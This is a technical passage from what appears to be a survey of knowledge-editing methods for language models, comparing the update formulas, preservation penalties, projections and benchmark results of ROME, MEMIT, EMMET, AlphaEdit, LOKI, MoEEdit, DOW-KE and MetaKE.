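In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) repeated the comparison on Llama-3-8B. They tried every layer and found that layer 1 gave the best results, with ROME scoring 94.15 and MEMIT 94.10.

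For a single fact, the two formulas can differ only in strength, so near-ties mean that the difference in strength was small or that the scores did not reflect it. Efficacy cannot show a difference when both formulas score 100, so the probability margin is more informative. On paraphrases in GPT-2 XL, the new object was on average 71.74 percentage points more probable than the old one after either kind of edit. An edit that supplied only 30 percent of the residual would be unlikely to match the full edit so closely. The subjects' keys therefore probably have leverage well above the average token's, unless the experiment used a λ much smaller than 15,000. In Llama-2, the margin on paraphrases fell from 68.65 points with ROME to 57.80 with MEMIT, so the shrinkage had an effect there.

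Meng and colleagues found that ROME generalized better than MEMIT when they wrote only a few facts into GPT-J, and they suggested ROME's exact constraint as the likely reason. But they edited one layer with ROME and six with MEMIT. In the results above, where each method edits one layer, the difference on paraphrases is only 0.2 points in GPT-J. The gap is 5 points in Llama-2, which fits their explanation better.

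### Batches of up to 10,000 facts

Gupta and colleagues then compared EMMET with MEMIT on batches of 4 to 10,000 facts from a version of CounterFact without conflicting edits. They also tested both methods on zsRE. The two methods scored almost identically across batch sizes, whether they edited one layer or several, except that in Llama-2 MEMIT did slightly better with one layer and EMMET slightly better with several.

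To make EMMET work, they had to alter it. The matrix D was often ill-conditioned, meaning that its largest eigenvalue was many times its smallest, as happens when a batch contains similar keys. Inverting such a matrix magnifies rounding errors. After trying several values on batches of different sizes, they replaced D with

D + 0.1I

MEMIT differs from EMMET by exactly this correction. With the same C, the corrected EMMET is MEMIT with λ = 0.1, so the experiment compared two soft methods that weight preservation differently.

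At most 6,400 keys can be linearly independent in GPT-2 XL, so its largest batch, 10,000 facts, could not in general be memorized exactly. For that batch, D has at least 3,600 zero eigenvalues and no inverse. The formula returned an answer only because of the 0.1, and that answer was a least-squares compromise.

How much the correction softens an edit depends on the scale of C. If C is the plain average, a typical leverage in GPT-J is 16,384, and adding 0.1 affects only combinations of facts with very small eigenvalues. If C already includes the factor of 15,000, a typical leverage is about 1.1, and a single edit supplies roughly 92 percent of its residual.

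The correction also explains why EMMET and MEMIT reached the same peak score when Gupta and colleagues varied the weight on preservation, with EMMET peaking at a larger weight. Once 0.1 is on the diagonal, multiplying C by a weight w makes EMMET the same as MEMIT with λ = 0.1w. The two curves should then have the same peak, with EMMET's at ten times the weight. Gupta and colleagues instead reason that a stronger constraint on memorization needs more preservation to balance it, but this weight has no effect on an exact update, because rescaling C leaves the update unchanged.

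### Does exactness help?

Gupta and colleagues suspected that MEMIT's approximate memorization was one cause of the decline in general ability that other researchers had seen after editing, so they expected an exact constraint to do less harm. They wrote five separate batches of 256 facts into Llama-2 with each method, then tested the model on four tasks from GLUE, a standard language-understanding benchmark. The tasks covered sentiment, paraphrase, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a sentence is grammatical. Both methods damaged performance to a similar degree.

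MEMIT allows some memorization error in exchange for less disturbance to the preserved keys' outputs, so for the same targets its disturbance can't be larger than EMMET's. EMMET's update has no memorization error, so its value under MEMIT's objective is λ times its disturbance. MEMIT's update has the lowest possible value, and that value includes any memorization error as well as λ times its disturbance. The objective therefore gives no reason to expect that storing the new values exactly protects the model.

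Gupta and colleagues attribute the lack of gain from exactness to the averaged target key. It only approximates the key in an actual prompt, so they see little use in meeting a condition exactly there. This explanation is plausible. If the cross-talk coefficient is 0.8 in one context and 1.1 in another, reducing both by 5 percent matters less than the difference between them. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the extreme case is a one-token subject at the start of the prompt, where even an exact edit at the averaged key mostly failed.

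On the other facts in CounterFact, however, Yang and colleagues found that edits with the averaged key succeeded 96.2 percent of the time in GPT-2 XL and 99.8 percent in GPT-J, so the average is usually close enough for the edit to work. The simpler explanation is that the experiments could hardly have shown a benefit from exactness. For single facts, both methods were at or near 100 percent efficacy, and for batches, the correction had made EMMET's edits soft. A direct test of the averaging explanation would compare exact and soft edits that take the key from the editing prompt alone. Gupta and colleagues built p-ROME, a version of ROME with such keys, when they repaired the original code.

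Other experiments do show effects of moving toward exactness, both good and bad. The repeated passes on GPT-2 XL raised top-prediction accuracy by about 21 points on the editing prompts and lowered it by about 6 on neighbors. Yoon and colleagues varied λ for batches of 1,024 facts in Llama-3 and got a clear optimum:

| MEMIT's λ | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
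| 100 | 92.63 | 89.79 | 53.03 | 73.55 |
| 10,000 | 93.51 | 88.99 | 53.00 | 73.53 |
| 50,000 | 97.71 | 92.70 | 73.19 | 86.49 |
| 100,000 | 88.04 | 81.74 | 80.15 | 83.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 33.15 | 31.18 | 87.64 | 40.73 |

The nearly exact edits at the top of the table did worse on all three tests than the softer edit at λ = 50,000. Even their efficacy was lower, presumably because such large updates also disrupted the prompts that state the new facts. In a search over its own tuning constant, EMMET's best score was 74.23, with a neighborhood score of 53.50. These results are close to MEMIT's for small λ, as the algebra predicts. For batches of this size, soft memorization had an advantage in Llama-3, but only with a well-chosen λ.

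The balance also depends on how the facts are divided into batches. Yoon and colleagues wrote 4,096 facts into Llama-3 in batches of various sizes, one after another. Four batches of 1,024 gave the best overall results and a single batch of 4,096 gave the worst, although larger batches preserved neighboring facts better. The objective may explain these results, because it penalizes a single batch for its whole departure from the original outputs, but penalizes each batch in a series only for its departure from the outputs that the previous batch left. Splitting the facts into several batches therefore weakens preservation, much as a smaller λ would.

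## What changes when the preservation term is changed?

MEMIT's penalty on the preserved keys is one case of a more general penalty. For any symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues, an editor can choose the update Δ that minimizes

‖ΔK_E − R‖² + tr(ΔMΔᵀ)

The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second is the cost of changing the layer. If M has eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of length 1, with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, …, the cost is

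μ₁‖Δu₁‖² + μ₂‖Δu₂‖² + …

Each eigenvalue is therefore a price on changing the layer's response to one direction in key space. Setting the gradient to zero gives

Δ = RK_Eᵀ(M + K_EK_Eᵀ)⁻¹

For a single fact, the update simplifies to r k∗ᵀM⁻¹ / (1 + ρ), where ρ = k∗ᵀM⁻¹k∗ replaces the leverage. The edit supplies a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the residual r. Setting M = λC gives MEMIT, and setting M = C while requiring the edit to store the new pair exactly gives ROME. The methods below differ mostly in what they use instead of C.

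### Adding the keys of earlier edits

If the columns of K_p are the target keys of earlier edits, adding K_pK_pᵀ to M adds ‖ΔK_p‖² to the cost. This term is the total squared change in the outputs that those edits set.

In an earlier example, C had rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and a first edit made the key (1, 1) return (3, 1). A second edit, at the key (1, −1), moved that output to (3, −0.2). The table shows the second edit again, with w times the outer product of (1, 1) with itself added to C:

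| Weight w on the first edit's key | Row that multiplies incoming keys | Shift in the first edit's output, as a share of the second residual | Disturbance to the preserved keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, −0.80) | −0.60 | 3.2 |
| 1 | (0.33, −0.67) | −0.33 | 3.6 |
| 10 | (0.47, −0.53) | −0.07 | 4.6 |
| unlimited | (0.50, −0.50) | 0 | 5.0 |

For soft updates like MEMIT's, a weight of 1 makes a series of batches end at exactly the same weight matrix as a single batch containing all the facts, if the edits are to one layer and the keys and target values are fixed. This is the recursive least squares described earlier. In practice the equivalence is only approximate, because the search for each new value starts from the edited model. The equivalence also means that the term does not make similar facts with conflicting values any easier to store.

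The preservation term matters a lot in long sequences of edits. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) notes that without the term, methods like MEMIT typically corrupt a model within a few hundred single edits, and adds it to MEMIT before testing up to 10,000 edits.

### Penalizing the size of the change

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) wrote 10,000 facts into Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. With MEMIT, the norms of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original size. Since every layer adds its outputs to the same hidden state, outputs with very large norms from a few layers outweigh the rest. Before editing, the MLP in layer 8 contributed about 1 percent of the summed norms of these outputs. Afterwards it contributed almost 40 percent, and the five edited layers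 together 85 percent.

Their remedy adds λₙ‖Δ‖² to MEMIT's objective, the same regularization that helps when C comes from too little text. This makes M = λC + λₙI. The closed form survives:

Δ = RK_Eᵀ(λC + K_EK_Eᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

For Llama-3, λ is set to 15,000 and λₙ to 20. If C is an average, the new λₙ term outweighs the old λ term only along eigenvectors of C with eigenvalues below 20/15,000, or about 0.0013.

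The overall scores after 10,000 CounterFact edits were as follows:

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 74.2 | 67.9 | 50.1 |
| MEMIT with the norm term | 74.5 | 74.9 | 71.9 |
| MEMIT with the norm term and early stopping | 74.6 | 76.0 | 73.7 |

Early stopping changes the target value by ending gradient descent soon after the new object becomes the most probable answer. The usual search continues until the model assigns a much higher probability to the edited fact than to facts it learned in training. The norm term alone did not stop Llama-3 from writing repetitively. With that term, its score for varied text was 367, about the same as MEMIT's 373, and adding early stopping raised it to 524. So part of the damage came from the target values, which changing M cannot fix.

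The same norm term did not help EMMET. In Llama-2, it lowered the overall score from 76.3 to 74.1 at the best setting for editing, and it brought no appreciable gain on general tasks at any setting Gupta and colleagues report. They do not settle why, but a likely reason is that an exact edit must produce the whole residual regardless of M. The norm term can change the direction of such an edit but cannot weaken it, whereas in MEMIT it does both.

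Like ROME's objective, the penalty applies to each update separately, so it slows the growth of the weights without capping it.

### AlphaEdit's projection

*AlphaEdit* (2024) replaces the graded prices in C with a hard rule about which directions an edit may use. The method first computes the eigenvectors of C and keeps only those whose eigenvalues are close to zero (at most 0.01). If the kept eigenvectors are the columns of U₀, the matrix

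P = U₀U₀ᵀ

is a projection. Multiplying a key by P keeps its component along those eigenvectors and removes the rest. The method then requires the update to have the form Δ = AP, where A is any matrix of the right shape.

To see why preserved outputs do not move, take an eigenvector u whose eigenvalue is exactly zero. Then uᵀCu, the sum of the squared dot products of u with the preserved keys, is zero, so every one of those dot products must be zero. If all the kept eigenvalues are zero, Pk = 0 for every preserved key k, and therefore

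Δk = APk = 0

whatever A is. In real models C normally has an inverse, so none of its eigenvalues is exactly zero and the protection is approximate. With a threshold of τ, the total disturbance is at most τ‖Δ‖². (The same threshold is stricter if C is a sum than if it is an average.)

What remains is to fit the new values within the allowed directions. AlphaEdit minimizes

‖APK_E − R‖² + ‖AP‖² + ‖APK_p‖²

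which combines the memorization error with the norm and past-edit terms. The solution is again a formula:

Δ = RK_EᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K_EK_EᵀP + I)⁻¹

For a first edit with one fact, let q = Pk∗ be the part of the target key that survives the projection. The formula becomes

Δ = r qᵀ / (1 + qᵀq)

This is the general solution with P in place of M⁻¹. In effect, AlphaEdit applies a penalty of 1 to every allowed direction and an infinite penalty to all the others.

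The edit supplies ‖q‖²/(1 + ‖q‖²) of the residual, so it fails when the target key has little component in the allowed directions. It supplies 90 percent when ‖q‖ is 3, but only about 1 percent when ‖q‖ is 0.1. An exact edit would still be possible in the second case, but its row would have length 1/‖q‖ = 10, causing large side effects on any key with a component along q. If q is zero, no allowed update changes the output at k∗.

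*MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) measured how much ρ varies between facts, using 500 edit requests. The 95th percentile was 48.9 times the 5th on zsRE and four to five times the 5th on CounterFact. The effect of this variation depends on the size of ρ as well as its spread. If ρ ranged from 0.2 to 9.8, facts would receive between 17 and 91 percent of their residual, but if every ρ were above 100, all would receive at least 99 percent.

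### Projection compared with ROME's weighting

Suppose the preserved keys are (2, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the projection keeps only the second direction. Then C has rows (4, 0) and (0, 0.01), so ROME divides the two components of the target key by 4 and 0.01, while the projection multiplies them by 0 and 1. In the table, disturbance is the total squared change in the preserved outputs for a residual of length 1. The last column uses AlphaEdit's soft formula.

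| Target key | ROME's row | ROME's disturbance | Exact row after projection | Its disturbance | Share of the residual AlphaEdit writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (0.0006, 0.333) | 0.0011 | (0, 0.333) | 0.0011 | 90% |
| (2, 0.1) | (0.25, 5) | 0.5 | (0, 10) | 1 | 1% |
| (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1 | none exists | – | 0% |

For the first key, the two methods give nearly the same edit, because C⁻¹ already puts almost all of it in the rare direction. For the second, ROME gets half of the required response from the common direction. Its row is half as long as that of the exact projected edit, and it causes half the disturbance. The soft formula avoids that disturbance because it barely makes the edit. The third key is one of the preserved keys, so ROME overrides its old output, while the projection prevents the edit.

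ROME's weighting therefore never causes more disturbance than an exact projected edit for the same target pair, as its optimality proof requires. The argument for projection must depend on something the proof does not cover, such as how small disturbances accumulate over thousands of edits.

The results support that argument only in part. *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, made in batches of 100. AlphaEdit had an efficacy score of 98.9 and a neighborhood score of 67.9, against 65.7 and 51.6 for MEMIT. But standard MEMIT has neither a past-edit term nor a norm term, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the projection. Gupta and colleagues found that after 10,000 edits, AlphaEdit scored higher than MEMIT in Llama-3 (61.9 against 50.1) but lower in Llama-2 (56.7 against 67.9) and GPT-2 XL (69.2 against 74.2).

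Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ManiEdit* that the projection leaves too little room for the edit because it blocks every direction above the threshold. They keep C as a graded penalty for ordinary text and project away only from the keys of earlier edits. After 500 successive edits with long passages of text, their models stayed within 1 to 2 percent of their original performance on most general tasks, while models edited with the other methods collapsed within 100 to 200 edits.

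But their formula protects earlier edits only approximately, because it multiplies by C⁻¹ after projecting. In the example with earlier keys, (1, −1) is already orthogonal to (1, 1), so the projection does not change it. Multiplying by C⁻¹ then gives a multiple of (0.2, −0.8), which is not orthogonal to (1, 1), so the update still changes the output for that key. Exact protection requires the final row to be orthogonal to the old key, as (0.5, −0.5) is.

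### LOKI: a projection from the weights

LOKI also restricts an edit to certain directions, but it computes them from W₀ alone, without a corpus. In GPT-2 XL, it would confine the rows of Δ to the subspace of keys that W₀ maps to zero, which has at least 4,800 dimensions.

Eskandar and colleagues justify this choice with a theorem about training. Gradient steps add outer products of error signals and keys to the weights. Apart from the initial weights, every row of W₀ is therefore a combination of training keys, so W₀ sends any direction orthogonal to all those keys to zero. Applying this to the finished model also requires assuming that its keys resemble those it had during training, which they call a strong assumption.

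Preservation requires the converse, that ordinary keys have no component in the directions W₀ sends to zero. The theorem does not imply this. Suppose W₀ is the single row (1, 0) and an ordinary key is (1, 5). W₀ sends (0, 1) to zero, yet an edit with the row (0, 1) changes the output for that key by five times the residual. If the keys span the whole space, as they do when C is invertible, no nonzero direction is orthogonal to all of them, so the theorem does not show which directions are safe.

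The case for LOKI is therefore empirical. In layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3, Eskandar and colleagues measured a distance of 2.4 to 3.2 between its allowed directions and AlphaEdit's, versus 3.7 to 5.0 for random sets of directions, so the two overlap considerably but are not the same. After 1,000 successive zsRE edits, the locality score was 0.88 with the projection and 0.49 without it. A random projection of the same size would have been a more informative comparison, because any projection of that size can reduce damage.

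LOKI has no closed form. It runs gradient descent on the weights, projects each step, and chooses which layers to edit for each fact. After the 1,000 edits, its average over reliability, generalization and locality was 0.89, compared with 0.76 for AlphaEdit. When LOKI was restricted to AlphaEdit's layers, its average was 0.77. On this test, the directions from the weights worked about as well as those from a corpus, and most of LOKI's advantage came from choosing the layers.

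### MoEEdit: one residual shared among experts

Many recent models replace the single MLP in a layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller MLPs of which only a few process each token. A component called the router selects the experts and gives each a weight gₙ. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it selects 8 of 128. Each expert has its own key kₙ and projection matrix Wₙ, and the layer's output is

g₁W₁k₁ + g₂W₂k₂ + …

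An edit has to change this sum by r, so the right update for one expert depends on what the others contribute. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts all the experts into one least-squares problem. Placing the updates side by side makes one wide matrix, and stacking the weighted keys g₁k₁, g₂k₂, … makes one long key. The problem then has the same form as before.

Gu and colleagues protect ordinary text with a separate AlphaEdit projection Pₙ for each expert. Changing one layer's output alters the input to the routers above it, which may then select different experts. By keeping the output fixed on the preserved prompts, the projections also keep those routers' inputs fixed.

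With a norm penalty of weight λ, the formula for a single fact shows how the experts share the work. Writing qₙ for Pₙkₙ, expert n contributes

gₙ²‖qₙ‖² / (λ + g₁²‖q₁‖² + g₂²‖q₂‖² + …)

of the residual. If two experts have projected keys of equal length and router weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first contributes 16 times as much as the second. The weight enters twice because it scales both the expert's update and that update's effect on the output.

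With 128 experts and keys of 1,000 entries, the usual closed form requires inverting a 128,000 × 128,000 matrix. To avoid this, Gu and colleagues update one randomly chosen expert at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeat. They report better editing performance on CounterFact and zsRE than from adapting methods designed for ordinary MLPs. For small batches, the other form of MEMIT's solution would also avoid the large inverse, because its matrix has only one row and column per fact, or 100 × 100 for a hundred facts.

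### DOW-KE: optimizing the final behavior

The methods so far change what an edit preserves, but DOW-KE also changes how the edit fits the new facts. Chen and colleagues object that methods like MEMIT and AlphaEdit optimize a target hidden state and then install weights that do not produce it. When they tested AlphaEdit in Llama-3-8B, about 33 percent of the gap to the target hidden state remained after edits to all five layers. Each layer wrote only about half of its assigned share because of soft memorization, and later layers then changed the direction of what it had written.

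DOW-KE starts from the fact that the closed-form updates factor into two matrices:

Δ = RB

For MEMIT, B = K_Eᵀ(λC + K_EK_Eᵀ)⁻¹. B depends only on the keys and determines which inputs the edit responds to, while R determines what the edit writes. DOW-KE computes B by formula, with a projection included, and replaces R with a matrix that gradient descent adjusts in all the edited layers at once. This training raises the probability that the complete edited model gives the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model describes the subject. A second projection keeps the written vectors away from directions that ordinary outputs use.

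The table gives overall scores after 2,000 CounterFact edits. The third row shows Li and colleagues' method, which still computes the weights in closed form.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 77.4 | 82.6 | 59.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 83.9 | 89.2 | 84.6 |
| First and last layers only | 89.5 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| DOW-KE | 87.7 | 90.9 | 90.8 |

On zsRE, DOW-KE led the best closed-form method by about 3 to 6 points in each model.

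### The case for keeping the closed form

Chen and colleagues' objection applies only weakly to a single ROME edit. The equality constraint makes the edited layer output v∗ exactly when its input is k∗, and because only one layer is edited, the change doesn't have to propagate to a target in a higher layer. The search for v∗ already tests this output in the complete model, but it doesn't test the edit's effect at other token positions, which optimizing the weights directly takes into account.

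Edits that cover several layers do fall short, but correcting the shortfall does not always help. Chen and colleagues multiplied the finished update by various constants and got the best overall score at 0.9, which makes the edit slightly weaker than the formula does. Larger constants improved scores on efficacy and paraphrases but worsened them on neighbors.

A closed-form change also achieves much of DOW-KE's gain on neighbors in Llama-3. AlphaEdit's neighborhood score was 67.9 with its original threshold and 77.6 when Chen and colleagues chose the protected directions by their share of the total second moment, compared with 78.9 for DOW-KE. The 67.9 comes from earlier published results, so the settings may differ slightly. End-to-end optimization helped most clearly on paraphrases, where DOW-KE scored 95.6 and the modified AlphaEdit scored 90.1.

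DOW-KE keeps half of the closed form, because B still ties each edit to the keys of particular facts. The formula also lets an editor calculate, before changing any weights, the share of the residual that a soft update will write or the smallest disturbance that an exact update can cause. The editor can then choose another layer or decline the edit. Gradient descent gives no comparable figure in advance.

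MetaKE uses this predictability to answer part of the objection. During the search for the target value, it applies the closed-form update to the last edited layer and measures the resulting model's behavior, so the search can compensate for the expected shortfall. The final weights still come from the formula. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 100 edits and found that it broadly agreed with the gradient it approximates in 96 of them. One step with the shortcut reduced the loss 85 percent as much as one step with the gradient.
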